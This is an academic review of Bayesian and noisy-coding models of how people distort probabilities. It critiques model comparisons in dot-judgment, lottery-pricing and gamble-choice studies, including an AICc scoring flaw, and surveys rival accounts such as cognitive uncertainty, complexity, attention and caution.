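| Rival to the model with a free prior and free code | Samples in which the free model won | 95% interval for its advantage |
|---|---|---|
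| Free prior, with a code that matches it | 98.1% | 233 to 7,551 |
| Two-peaked prior, smoothed log-odds code | 100% | 7,178 to 13,033 |
| Bounded log-odds model | 100% | 7,519 to 13,400 |

These seemingly decisive margins depend on how the answers are scored. The model with a free prior and free code fitted best when Tong and colleagues treated answers as points on a continuous scale, but worst when they sorted the same answers into 200 narrow bins. Bootstrapping over people can't detect this problem because every sample uses the same scoring method.

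Tong and colleagues have no complete explanation, but they suggest that the flexible model may set motor noise very low and so fit tight clusters of answers, which the continuous method rewards more. The model with a matching code has an equally flexible prior, so the same effect might explain why it came second even though it predicts bias in the wrong direction. The direction of the bias is better evidence than the margins because it is visible in the answers before anyone fits a model and it contradicts both main rivals.

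The two peaks in the fitted prior should also remain if the assumed loss function is wrong. Tong and colleagues assume that people report the posterior mean. If people report the median instead, the fitted prior is wrong by a factor of J to the power of one quarter. With a log-odds code, this makes the prior about 2.3 times too high at 0.05 relative to 0.5. The error changes gradually along the scale, so it would tilt the peaks without creating or removing narrow ones. But it could easily make a flat prior look U-shaped, so the broad features of a fitted prior are less reliable.

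The shape of the code doesn't depend on the loss in this way, but estimating it requires separating signal noise from motor noise. With a log-odds code and a noise variance of 0.25, signal noise spreads raw readings by about 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.024 at p = 0.95. Motor noise of 0.03 would be a minor part of the spread at 0.5 and the larger part at 0.95. If a fit attributes too much of the spread to motor noise, it will exaggerate the code's precision near 0 and 1.

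Varying the noise would help separate it from the prior, and Tong and colleagues did vary how long each display stayed on the screen. However, their fitted model has one level of signal noise, one level of motor noise and one guessing rate for each person, so it doesn't use the variation that Hahn and colleagues found valuable.

Other features of the study also limit the conclusion about the code. The fitting procedure penalizes jagged curves, so smoothness partly determines the result wherever a person saw few displays. The researchers removed answers of exactly 0 and 100%, which could have helped measure precision at the ends of the range. The 26 people also completed different versions of the experiment. Five saw 740 displays whose proportions clustered around two values, thirteen saw 740 such displays followed by 100 or 396 with evenly spread proportions, and eight saw 942 clustered displays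 mixed with 198 evenly spread ones.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The Beijing students' estimates moved away from common values, while estimates in Tong and colleagues' experiment moved toward them. The number of trials is unlikely to explain this difference, since most people in both experiments judged roughly 700 to 1,100 displays.

The location of the common values may matter more. If people encode probabilities very precisely near 0 and 1, a prior can have little effect on their estimates there. With a log-odds code, a log prior with the same slope pulls estimates about twenty times as strongly at p = 0.3 as at p = 0.05. The common values in the Beijing experiment were within ten percentage points of 0 or 1, so the prior may have been too weak there to offset the contrast with earlier displays. This would explain a weak pull toward common values, but the fixed-code model still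 would not explain the contrast itself.

The speed of adaptation may be part of the explanation too. The tilt data fit the usual assumption that a code changes more slowly than a prior. The recovered prior was nearly flat, like the set of patterns in the experiment, while the code was finest for vertical and horizontal lines, which are common in everyday surroundings. But Frydman and Jin's participants became more sensitive to familiar probabilities after only a few dozen lotteries, as if the code had changed quickly.

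An experiment could test this directly by changing which proportions are common partway through, while showing the same people short and long displays before and after the change. Researchers could use the spread of answers at the two durations to tell whether precision had shifted to the newly common proportions, and the bias to tell whether people's expectations had shifted.

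## What the fitted models show

Researchers have tested several of these models on the same three data sets. One contains judgments of dot displays by 86 people. Of these, 75 took part in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiment and saw 200 to 600 dots at a time, and the other 11 came from Zhang and Maloney's 2012 work.

The second set is the lottery prices from the same 75 people. The experimenters made 165 lotteries by combining the eleven probabilities from the dot task with fifteen pairs of prizes, such as $25 or nothing, $100 or $50, and $800 or nothing. Fifty-one people gave 330 prices each, and the other 24 gave 165 each. To find each price, the experimenters offered a series of choices between the lottery and a sure amount, narrowing the range of possible prices after every answer.

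The third set comes from a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between gambles. Tong and colleagues kept only the gambles with two outcomes, stated probabilities and uncorrelated payoffs, which left 187,150 choices by 153 people. Some of these gambles involved losses.

### The 2020 comparison

The bounded log-odds model assumes that people use a log-odds scale, that they can represent only part of it, and that they allow for uncertainty according to p(1 − p). Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions with a factorial comparison of twelve models, one for each combination of scale (log-odds, plain probability or the scale behind Prelec's weighting function), bounds (present or absent) and allowance for uncertainty (varying with p or constant). Each of the other eleven models lacked at least one of the bounded log-odds model's assumptions.

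The criterion was the corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc:

$$\text{AICc} = 2\,\text{NLL} + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model makes a person's answers more probable, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and n is the number of trials. Lower scores are better. Each parameter adds a penalty of about two points when there are many trials, and the last term increases that penalty when there are few.

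The bounded log-odds model outperformed all eleven competing models. In a separate analysis, it described individuals' lottery prices better than any earlier model of decisions under risk.

Tong and colleagues refitted four of the twelve models to the dot data and also found that bounds improved the fit, as did an allowance that varied with p. But these assumptions made little difference in the experiment with two common proportions, where all four models fit worse than the best Bayesian model by nearly the same margin.

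None of the twelve models in the 2020 comparison treats a probability judgment as an inference from a noisy signal. The comparison therefore supports a bounded log-odds scale over the alternatives it included, but it did not test whether a Bayesian observer model would fit better.

### Fitting a code without a formula

Tong and colleagues compared the models by fitting each one to each person's answers separately. In their most flexible model, the prior is a curve specified by its height at 200 points on the scale from 0 to 1, and encoding precision is specified the same way. A computer adjusts both curves to make the person's answers as probable as possible, subject to a penalty for jaggedness. In the dot task, two noise levels and a guessing rate bring the total to 403 parameters.

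The main rival Bayesian models keep the free prior but restrict the code. These restrictions correspond to the theories that the theorem about bias unifies.

| Code | Encoding precision | Theory it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same everywhere | Distortion comes from the limits |
| Smoothed log-odds | High near 0 and 1, with two adjustable numbers | Log-odds codes |
| Matched | Proportional to the prior | Efficient coding |
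| Free | Any smooth shape | None in particular |

Other versions have a flat or bell-shaped prior. They have about as many parameters as the bounded log-odds model, so comparing them with it gives neither side the advantage of more flexible curves.

Besides AICc, the researchers used held-out likelihood. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of a person's trials and measured how well it predicted the remaining tenth. This guards against favoring a model that matches accidents in the data, which should not recur in the held-out trials. The test sets can be small, though, with only 16 or 17 trials for someone who gave 165 prices.

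### The rankings

The model with a free prior and a free code came first in all three tasks on both measures.

| | Dots | Prices | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform code | Clearly worse than the free code | Almost as good | Worst of all the models |
| Older models | Bounded log-odds model, behind the Bayesian models | Bounded log-odds model, behind the Bayesian models | Prelec's curve and the straight line in log-odds, behind the free code |
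| Fitted precision | Highest near 0 and 1 | Highest near 0 and 1 | Highest near 0 and 1 |
| Fitted prior | Sharp peak at 0.5 | One broad peak | Highest near 0 and 1 |

In the dot task, a Bayesian observer with a bell-shaped prior and a smoothed log-odds code also predicted held-out answers better than the bounded log-odds model. This is the fairest test of the two theories, because the models are about equally complex. The result suggests that a Bayesian treatment of log-odds fits people's judgments better than Zhang and colleagues' combination of a cut-off and an anchor.

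Much of that advantage concerns how much the answers vary. The earlier comparison of formulas implied that the bounded model needs four times the noise variance to produce the same bias. When fitted to people's answers, it does predict much more variability than they show. Tong and colleagues followed the model's published code, which leaves out the random sampling of dots. Including the sampling would probably not help, because it would add even more variability.

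The bounded model did not compete in the choice task, because its original form does not cover choices between two gambles.

### Why the restricted codes fall behind

If the code is uniform and the noise is low enough to keep judgments accurate near 0 and 1, nearly all the bias at other probabilities comes from the prior, as follows from the bias formula given earlier.

Tong and colleagues separated the sources of bias in each fitted model by recalculating its estimates on an imaginary scale from −1 to 2, on which 0 and 1 are no longer limits. With the free code, the limits had only a small effect in the dot task, and most of the inward bias came from the high precision near 0 and 1. With the uniform code, the fitted prior had a contorted shape, and the model still failed to reproduce the bias over the whole scale.

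In the pricing task, the model with a uniform code fit nearly as well as the model with a freely fitted code, because an oddly shaped prior compensated for the uniform code. The prices therefore give little evidence that the code is finer near 0 and 1, although the freely fitted code is finer there.

In the choice task, the prior stayed fairly flat and did not compensate. Tong and colleagues suggest that a stronger prior would have pushed the estimated probabilities closer together and made the model worse at predicting when people switch from one gamble to the other.

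The matched code uses one curve for both the prior and the precision, but fitting the dot data requires two. Precision has to be high near 0 and 1 to produce the inward bias, while the best-fitting prior peaks sharply at 0.5. If precision followed that prior, it would be highest at 0.5 and would push nearby estimates away from the middle. A prior that followed the precision would have no peak at 0.5.

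This argument is weaker for choices, where the free prior and the free code are both highest near 0 and 1. Efficient coding predicts this similarity, but the free code still fitted better than a code matched to the prior.

A smoothed log-odds code is much closer in shape to the free code, and it did better than a pure log-odds code in the dot task. In the pricing task, the best model without flexible curves combined this smoothed code with a bell-shaped prior. Most of the very large reported margin between that model and the free model comes from a flaw in the scoring.

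### Steadier answers at 50%

People's estimates of dot displays vary little near 0 and 1, as most of the theories predict. They also vary less at 0.5 than slightly to either side of it, so a graph of the variability has two humps. The bounded log-odds model and a Bayesian observer with a bell-shaped prior both predict a single hump.

A free prior can produce the dip by having a narrow peak at 0.5. If the peak and the noise near 0.5 both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the observer gives the signal a weight of one half, which reduces the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.05 to 0.025. Farther from 0.5, where the prior is nearly flat, the estimates vary about as much as the signals do.

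The prior's peak at 50% improves the fit to the scatter of the estimates but somewhat worsens the fit to their averages, because it also pulls estimates on either side toward 50%. It is also unclear whether the peak represents an expectation, since the experiment did not show 50% more often than the other ten values. A simpler explanation is that people say "50" whenever the two colours look about equal, just as they favour other round numbers. In a model with no other way to represent this habit, it would have to appear in the prior.

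Two AI models that handle both images and text, InternVL3-14B and Qwen-VL2.5-7B, also gave steadier answers near 50%. They overestimated small shares of dots and underestimated large ones, but this inverse-S pattern disappeared when Tong and colleagues replaced the pictures with strings of black and white circles. The researchers think the models' mechanism is probably different from the one in people. If so, more than one mechanism can produce both the bias and the lower variability near 50%.

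### From prices to probabilities

A lottery price depends on how someone treats the money as well as the probability. If the larger prize is x, the smaller is y, and the value of an amount is that amount raised to the power α, then a price implies the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{price}^{\alpha}-y^{\alpha}}{x^{\alpha}-y^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose someone pays $18 for a 10% chance of $100. With α = 1, the implied weight is 0.18, but with α = 0.8 it is 0.25. The same price can therefore imply moderate or severe distortion, depending on α.

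Tong and colleagues fitted the models in two stages. They first converted each price into an implied weight and fitted the prior and code to those weights, as though people had reported them directly. They then kept the prior and code fixed, and adjusted α and the noise in the prices to fit the original prices. The final score is based on the original prices, so every model is compared on the same data.

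The first stage can still make an error in pricing look like an error in the probability weight. With α = 1, a $5 error in pricing the lottery for $100 or $50 changes the implied weight by 0.10, while the same error for the lottery for $800 or nothing changes it by less than 0.01. A method that treats the weights as direct reports ignores how much less reliable some of them are. The second stage may also produce a different α from the one used to calculate the weights, in which case the prior and code no longer belong to the model being tested. Fitting all the parameters at once would avoid both problems.

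The source of the noise also affects the comparison with the bounded log-odds model. In the Bayesian models, the perceived probability varies from trial to trial. With α = 1, a change of 0.05 in the weight moves the price of the $800 lottery by $40 and the price of a $25 lottery by $1.25, so prices vary more for larger prizes. The bounded model gives each probability a fixed weight and adds noise only to the price. Since even the uniform code outperformed the bounded model here, the treatment of noise may explain more of the Bayesian advantage than the shape of the weighting curve does.

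### Counting 403 parameters

The free model has 403 parameters for each person, so it might just reproduce that person's data. Tong and colleagues reply that the penalty for jagged curves ties neighbouring heights together, which makes the effective number of parameters far lower. They still count every height when they calculate AICc, and they say a more accurate count would only increase the free model's lead.

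That reply is wrong for the prices if they applied the AICc formula as printed. The formula makes sense only when there are more trials than parameters. In the pricing task, the free model has 406 parameters, and most people gave 330 prices. The divisor in the last term is therefore 330 − 407 = −77, which makes the term −4,292. Adding 2k = 812 gives a total penalty of −3,480, which improves the free model's score instead of worsening it.

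Over all 75 people, this false bonus totals 190,767 points. The free model's reported lead over the model with a bell-shaped prior and a smoothed log-odds code is 205,090 points when the scoring treats prices as continuous and 196,521 when it sorts them into bins. The bonus therefore accounts for 93% of the lead with continuous prices and 97% with binned prices.

The free model is still ahead by about 6,400 points of log-likelihood with continuous scoring, and 2,100 with bins, after the bonus is removed and the simpler model's ten parameters are allowed for. Averaged over 20,790 prices, this lead makes a typical observed price 36% more probable under the free model with continuous scoring, and 11% more probable with bins. With a penalty of two points per parameter, the lead justifies the free model only if it has fewer than about 95 effective parameters per person with continuous scoring,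 or 38 with bins. Nobody has calculated how many effective parameters it has.

In the dot task, the same flaw affects only the 24 people with fewer than 403 trials. The other 62 scores include a real, heavy penalty, so the free model's first place in this task is more credible.

The AICc totals for the choice data are also doubtful, because predicting every choice by tossing a coin would score better. Tong and colleagues report 335,287 for the free model and 484,724 for Prelec's curve, the best of the older formulas. Lower is better, and the coin toss would score 2 × 187,150 × ln 2, or about 259,400. The free model's parameter penalty could explain its high total. But Prelec's curve has few parameters, and its choice rule can closely match a coin toss by making people almost insensitive to value. Either the fitting procedure failed to find good parameter values for Prelec's curve, or the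 published totals are not ordinary AICc scores.

Held-out likelihood is the better evidence for the free model because it does not depend on a parameter count. But most held-out trials in the dot and pricing tasks use the same eleven probabilities as the fitting trials. A model that captures how someone usually answers at 5% will predict that person's other answers at 5%, whether or not the person is Bayesian.

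A useful comparison for the free model would be a purely descriptive model of the dot task, with a separate average and spread for the answers at each of the eleven probabilities. If the descriptive model predicted the held-out answers equally well, the free model's success would show only that people answer consistently. Holding out all the trials at some probabilities, such as 10%, would be a harder test.

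### What could count against the model

The objection is part of a wider dispute about Bayesian models in psychology. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing the prior, the likelihood and the loss after seeing the data. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bayes' rule is a framework for building theories, and particular models built with it can fail. *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the debate and recommended giving up the claim of optimality and using data to estimate people's priors.

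Tong and colleagues' fits follow that recommendation in estimating the prior, although they still describe the decoding as optimal. The difficulty is that a free prior can accommodate almost any average bias. Away from the limits, and when the noise is small, rearranging the earlier bias formula gives

$$f(p) \propto J(p)\,\exp\!\left[\int J(p)\,\text{Bias}(p)\,dp\right]$$

For any smooth bias and any encoding precision, this expression gives a prior that would produce the bias. For example, if someone's estimates are 10% farther from 0.5 than the truth and their precision is 10 everywhere, a prior 3.5 times as high at 0 and 1 as at 0.5 would explain their bias. Average judgments at one noise level therefore cannot refute the free model. The scatter of the answers constrains the model more, because the scatter helps determine the precision.

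Tong and colleagues answer the charge that their model can fit anything by saying that their main finding is the shape of the code. A flexible model could have returned any shape, yet precision was highest near 0 and 1 in every task, and in nearly every person in the dot task. This is a good reply, since nothing in the fitting procedure requires that shape. But it does not show that people decode signals by Bayes' rule. People who count a few remembered instances would also give less variable answers near 0 and 1, and fitting the model to those answers could also produce a code that is more precise there.

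The fitted priors are less consistent than the codes. For the same 75 people and the same eleven probabilities, the prior appears to have a sharp peak at 0.5 when they judge dots and a broad peak when they price lotteries. The prior fitted to choices, which came from different people and gambles, is highest at the ends of the probability scale. Different tasks might bring different expectations to mind, but unless we can predict those expectations, the prior is only whatever makes the model fit. Tong and colleagues say that the detailed individual curves for the choice data probably reflect considerable overfitting.

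A stricter test would estimate the prior and code from one set of trials and use them unchanged to predict judgments in another. For example, researchers could fit the model to judgments of displays shown for a long time, then predict judgments of brief displays by changing only the signal noise. The model would fail if these predictions were wrong and only a new prior could correct them. The experiment with two common proportions came closest to such a test, because the displays determined in advance where the peaks of the prior should be.

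## Whether the same noise explains choices between gambles

People judging a proportion from a cloud of dots can't know its true value, but the odds of a gamble are stated, so it is not obvious what someone pricing a 90% chance of $25 could be uncertain about. Supporters of the noise account answer that the person must still work out what that chance is worth, and that this step is imprecise. Others think the weights people give to probabilities express real attitudes to risk, such as a reluctance to give up a sure thing, or come from processes that involve no inference about probability.

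Woodford (2025), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, starts with the noise account in its simplest form. A person wants only to earn as much as possible on average. They know the prize X exactly but have a noisy signal r of the stated probability p. The best price to put on the gamble is X times the posterior mean of p, so the weighting function is the median of that estimate over many encounters with the same gamble:

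$$w(p) = \text{median of } E[p\,|\,r] \text{ given } p$$

This person is indifferent to risk but will seem to have several attitudes to it. If they treat a 10% chance as 17%, they will pay up to $4.25 for a 10% chance of winning $25, which looks like a taste for risk. They will also pay up to $4.25 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, which looks like a dislike of risk. Both results reverse when the probabilities are large. Tversky and Kahneman called this combination the fourfold pattern.

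Woodford applies the same reasoning to a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, people receive 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, they receive 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same final sums, but 84% took the certain option in the first and 69% took the gamble in the second. In Woodford's account, the initial gift adds the same amount to both options, so it does not affect the comparison. Any noise that makes a sure 500 seem larger than an even chance of 1,000 will therefore lead people to prefer the certain option when the sums are gains and the gamble when they are losses.

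### Asking people how sure they are

If noise causes probability weighting, people who are less sure of their answers should show stronger weighting. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber asked 500 people to price lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability. After each price, participants gave their percentage certainty that the lottery's value to them was within 50 cents of that price. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this figure. Another 500 people estimated the probability that some balls had come from one of two bags, and said how certain they were that the correct answer was within one percentage point of theirs. All 1,000 also forecast the American stock market.

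People expressed some uncertainty about 83% of the lottery prices, 93% of the judgments about bags and 97% of the forecasts. The table gives the slopes from Enke and Graeber's regressions, which measure how strongly people's answers responded to the facts. A slope of 1 would mean full sensitivity.

| Answer, and what it should respond to | Slope with no uncertainty | Slope with 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
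| Lottery price, to the stated probability | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Judgment about the bags, to the correct probability | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The same judgment in log-odds, to the base rate | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| The same judgment in log-odds, to the balls drawn | 0.37 | 0.27 |

When people reported no uncertainty, their median price showed almost no probability weighting. In all three tasks, including the stock forecasts, sensitivity fell steadily from the most certain quarter of answers to the least certain. The reports also seem to reflect real uncertainty. When people priced the same lottery twice, their two reports of uncertainty correlated at 0.70, and their two prices tended to differ more when they were more uncertain (a correlation of 0.27).

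These are only correlations, so Enke and Graeber also made the tasks harder. Some participants had to price lotteries that paid with a probability of, for example, (7 × 6/2 − 11)%, which is 10%. This raised average uncertainty by 45% for lotteries, and a similar change raised it by 48% for the bags. In an earlier pair of experiments, the computer drew the probability at random from within five percentage points of the usual figure. This raised uncertainty by 23% without changing the average chance of winning. Each time, people's answers moved closer to the middle. If the weighting function were a fixed taste, rewriting 10% as an arithmetic problem should not have changed it.

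The experiments show that added noise compresses prices. They are less informative about how much noise there is when the screen just shows "10%", because the sum gives people something new to be unsure about. They also give only modest support to the idea that a person has the same level of noise in every task. People's uncertainty about the stock market had a correlation of only 0.19 with their average uncertainty about lotteries and 0.35 with their average uncertainty about the bags. Each person made only one stock forecast, which would weaken both correlations.

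### A default or a guess

Enke and Graeber describe all these answers with one equation. A person thinks about the problem and reaches a noisy answer s, then combines it with a default d:

$$\text{answer} = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)d$$

The weight λ falls as noise rises. The default, which serves as the prior mean, is the answer the person would give without thinking. Enke and Graeber estimated it at 0.43 of the prize for lotteries and 0.52 for the bags. In their model, noise affects the answer as a whole, and they take no position on whether it comes from the probability, the money or the arithmetic. If the noise is constant, the equation gives a straight line. They get an inverse-S curve from the finding that people are less uncertain when the probability is near 0 or 1.

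The same equation describes someone who never combines a prior with noisy evidence. Suppose a person prices a 90% chance of a prize correctly four times in five and otherwise names a random fraction of the prize. The average price is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 of the prize, which is what the Bayesian observer in the first worked example would report. Enke and Graeber accept both interpretations of the equation.

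Looking beyond the average could distinguish occasional guessing from Bayesian inference. Occasional guesses would leave most of this person's prices near 0.90, so the median would hardly move. A Bayesian observer's whole distribution of answers would shift to around 0.82. Enke and Graeber's graphs show that the medians of the less certain answers are clearly compressed. Occasional guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, although guessing on more than half of the trials could.

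### Bids for 110 gambles

In their lottery study, Khaw and colleagues specified where the noise enters. They had 28 students use a slider to bid for gambles that offered gains, or to bid to avoid gambles that involved losses. The 110 gambles combined eleven probabilities with five sums between $5.55 and $22.20, each as a gain or a loss. Each student saw either 50 or 80 of them, eight times each, so the experimenters could measure the scatter of the bids as well as their average.

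In their model, people encode the probability as log-odds and the payoff as a logarithm, both with noise, and then make another error when they translate their sense of value into dollars. The bids are otherwise the best possible for maximizing average earnings.

The logarithmic code for money leads to a prediction about the size of the stakes. A Bayesian observer with this code shrinks the payoff toward the typical payoff. If C is the bid, then for any given probability,

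$$\text{average of } \log\frac{C}{pX} = \alpha_p + \beta_p \log X, \qquad -1 < \beta_p < 0$$

where X is the size of the payoff. If β is −0.2, for example, doubling the prize raises the bid by only 74%. The students' bids followed this rule closely. With a 20% chance of winning, they typically bid more than the gamble's average payout when the prize was small and less when it was large. The effect was strongest for small probabilities. Khaw and colleagues explain this by assuming that precision takes effort, which people have less reason to spend on a payoff they will probably not receive.

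The table compares versions of the model using the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| All three kinds of noise | 3,236 |
| No noise in the payoff | 3,242 |
| Best of five versions of prospect theory | 3,284 |
| No noise in matching value to dollars | 3,317 |
| Noise in the computed average payout, instead of in its parts | 3,958 |
| No noise in the probability | 4,005 |

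Noise in the probability matters most by far. The poor score for noise in the computed average payout is also useful to know, because experiments that vary only the probability or only the payoff can't distinguish that model from one with noise in the probability and payoff separately.

The lead over prospect theory is statistically large, but some of it may come from how the models treat the scatter of the bids. The versions of prospect theory give every bid the same proportional error, whereas the students' bids varied more when the probability was small. The scores also describe an average student built from the group's medians. When Khaw and colleagues fitted the students who made 640 bids separately from those who made 400, the noise in the probability was almost twice as large in the first group (2.28 against 1.19 in log-odds). They suggest fatigue as the reason, though the two groups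 also saw different probabilities.

### How large the noise has to be

Khaw and colleagues argue that this noise resembles the noise in perception, and it does have a similar form. The screen showed each probability as both a number and a pair of bars. Comparing the logarithms of the two bars' lengths would give the log-odds, as comparing the logarithms of two dot counts does.

The amount of noise is harder to reconcile with perception. For the average student, its standard deviation was 1.60 in log-odds, so a stated 50% would produce a signal below 17% or above 83% about a third of the time. If this noise came from looking at the bars, people would misjudge the length of each by a factor of three or more about as often, but people judge length much more accurately than that.

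Judgments of dots allow a similar comparison. With noise of 1.60 and the prior that Khaw and colleagues assume, people would treat a stated 10% as about 25%. The students in Beijing who judged dots had log-odds slopes of around 0.8, which would require roughly half as much noise. People can't be worse at reading a number than at guessing it from a cloud of dots, so most of the noise in lottery prices must enter after reading, when people decide what the number implies for the price. The same mathematics may describe both tasks, but that doesn't mean the same noise affects both.

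The third kind of noise helps explain why the crossover in choices between gambles is usually below 0.5. Someone who knows that their bids contain proportional errors should lower them all a little, because overbidding by half costs more than underbidding by a third. Given the fitted noise, the reduction should be about 8%, which moves the crossover to a little over 0.4 without any special assumption about the prior.

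This account also explains why pricing a gamble and choosing between two options can reveal different attitudes to risk. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, people chose between a gamble and a sure sum, and doubling both amounts did not change their choices. When choosing, people have noisy impressions of both amounts and shrink both, so the effects cancel. When they name a price, they shrink only the prize. Prospect theory does not predict this difference because it gives a gamble the same value whether people price it or choose it.

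### The same pattern without risk

Removing the risk from a gamble directly tests whether the weights express attitudes to risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one example, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the "mirror" version, it pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who values the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

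The 184 people in the main experiment made much the same errors in both versions. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse for losses. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People whose valuations were further from the average payout in one version also tended to be further from it in the other (a correlation of 0.68). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, as everyone would be expected to do if risk preferences caused it.

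Using four boxes instead of 100, to make the arithmetic easier, changed the results little. University students playing for five times the money showed a weaker pattern in both versions, and their pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

Mirrors also produced apparent loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The effect was about 80% as strong as in lotteries. Noise in the probability does not explain this, because these tasks used even chances, which an observer with a symmetrical prior judges correctly on average. Lotteries and mirrors therefore resemble each other in ways the inverse-S curve does not cover. Oprea attributes the resemblance to shallow rules of thumb that people use to avoid the effort of valuing the options properly. In support, Oprea found that changing how people were asked for a value altered their answers about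 four times as much as removing the risk did.

### The dispute over confused participants

Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed these data and concluded that a confusing design had produced the result. Three-quarters of the participants made errors on the questions that checked whether they understood the task. Their valuations were very noisy, and they valued a clearly worse option above a better one (a 10% chance of $25 above a 25% chance of $25, for instance) five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. The finding that people value lotteries and mirrors equally came from this group. The remaining quarter largely valued the mirrors correctly.

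The objection is serious because Oprea deliberately made the two sets of instructions almost identical. Anyone who missed the difference would price a mirror as a lottery, and the two prices would match simply because of the misreading. Oprea found nearly the same results among people who saw the mirrors before any lotteries, which rules out habits carried over from the lotteries but not misreading.

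In a longer response to an early draft of the comment, Oprea objected that some of the criticisms refute claims the article never made and did not need for its argument that complexity influences valuations. The blog Data Colada had presented the article as saying that prospect theory gives the wrong explanation for people's choices. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea calls this "not quite right", because prospect theory has always been a descriptive theory and researchers have never agreed about what it describes. Oprea is right on that point, since a curve that summarizes how people price lotteries remains accurate even if they price mirrors the same way.

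Both sides attribute the errors in valuing mirrors to people who did not think the problem through, so they disagree less than they seem to. Dropping everyone who made a comprehension error also removes the people whose distortion should be strongest if noise causes it. The most useful evidence is how the careful quarter priced lotteries. If they valued mirrors correctly but still showed the full fourfold pattern in lotteries, general carelessness would not explain their weighting.

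Even then, they would not necessarily be expressing a taste for risk. A careful person can calculate a mirror's value exactly by multiplying 0.9 by $25, but no such calculation tells them what a 90% chance of $25 is worth to them. They could therefore be sure of the mirror's value and still be unsure of the lottery's. Asking these participants how certain they were of each value, as Enke and Graeber did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

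### Attention, caution and rules of thumb

Other accounts produce the same curve without a prior over probabilities. In 2022, Veronika Zilker and Thorsten Pachur traced it to where people look. In the model they used, people build up evidence for each option over time and discount whichever one they are not looking at. Suppose people count the option they are not looking at as half its value and spend 60% of the time looking at the gamble. They will be indifferent between the gamble and a sure sum 14% above its average payout, so a 10% chance of winning counts as 11.4%. If they look at the gamble only 40% of the time, a 90% chance counts as 79%. An inverse-S curve would follow if people looked longer at the gamble when the chance of winning was small and longer at the sure sum when the chance was large.

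Zilker and Pachur simulated such choices, fitted prospect theory to them, and found that biases in attention appeared as systematic changes in the weighting function. They found related patterns in published data. An experiment could separate this account from the Bayesian one by steering people's gaze while keeping the numbers equally easy to read. The weights should then change only if attention matters. The attention account explains less about judgments of dots or bags, where people are not comparing two options.

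Ole Peters and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people weight probabilities out of caution. The decision-maker has less information than the experimenter and more to lose, and so assumes a wider distribution of outcomes. If both distributions are bell curves and the decision-maker's is 1.5 times as wide, an outcome that has a 10% chance of falling below a certain point in the experimenter's distribution has about a 20% chance in the decision-maker's. This resembles Martins's idea that people doubt a stated number. The caution proposal predicts less weighting when people can inspect the boxes or dice themselves. It does not predict more weighting in people whose answers vary more from trial to trial, and it has no obvious application to mirrors, where the payment is certain.

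A third possibility is that people mix careful evaluation with a rule of thumb, such as naming half the prize. Carlos Alós-Ferrer published a general model of this type in 2018, in which a fast automatic process sometimes settles a choice before a slower, noisy evaluation can. Averages can't distinguish such a mixture from Bayesian shrinkage, for the same reason that they can't detect random guessing, but response times might. Alós-Ferrer's model predicts that errors will be faster than correct answers when the rule of thumb conflicts with careful evaluation, and slower when the two agree. A mixture should also leave a separate cluster of prices at the rule's answer, whereas Bayesian shrinkage would shift all the prices.

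All these theories, including the Bayesian one, have to explain why people who sample a gamble repeatedly, instead of reading a description of it, often underweight rare outcomes rather than overweight them. Khaw and colleagues point out that small samples can explain this. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 48% chance of never seeing a win. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that their measure of uncertainty may not account for the reversal.

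The Bayesian account differs most clearly from its rivals in its predictions about expectations. If the default is a prior, changing what people expect should change the weights, especially for people who are least certain. Frydman and Jin's participants responded to the probabilities they had recently seen, and new limits on the range shifted prices in the experiments by Bedi and colleagues, but neither result shows that uncertain people respond more. Enke and Graeber tested this by increasing the number of possible outcomes from two to ten without changing anything relevant to the correct answer. If people treat all outcomes as equally likely by default, adding outcomes should have lowered their answers, especially those of the less certain, but the results were mixed.
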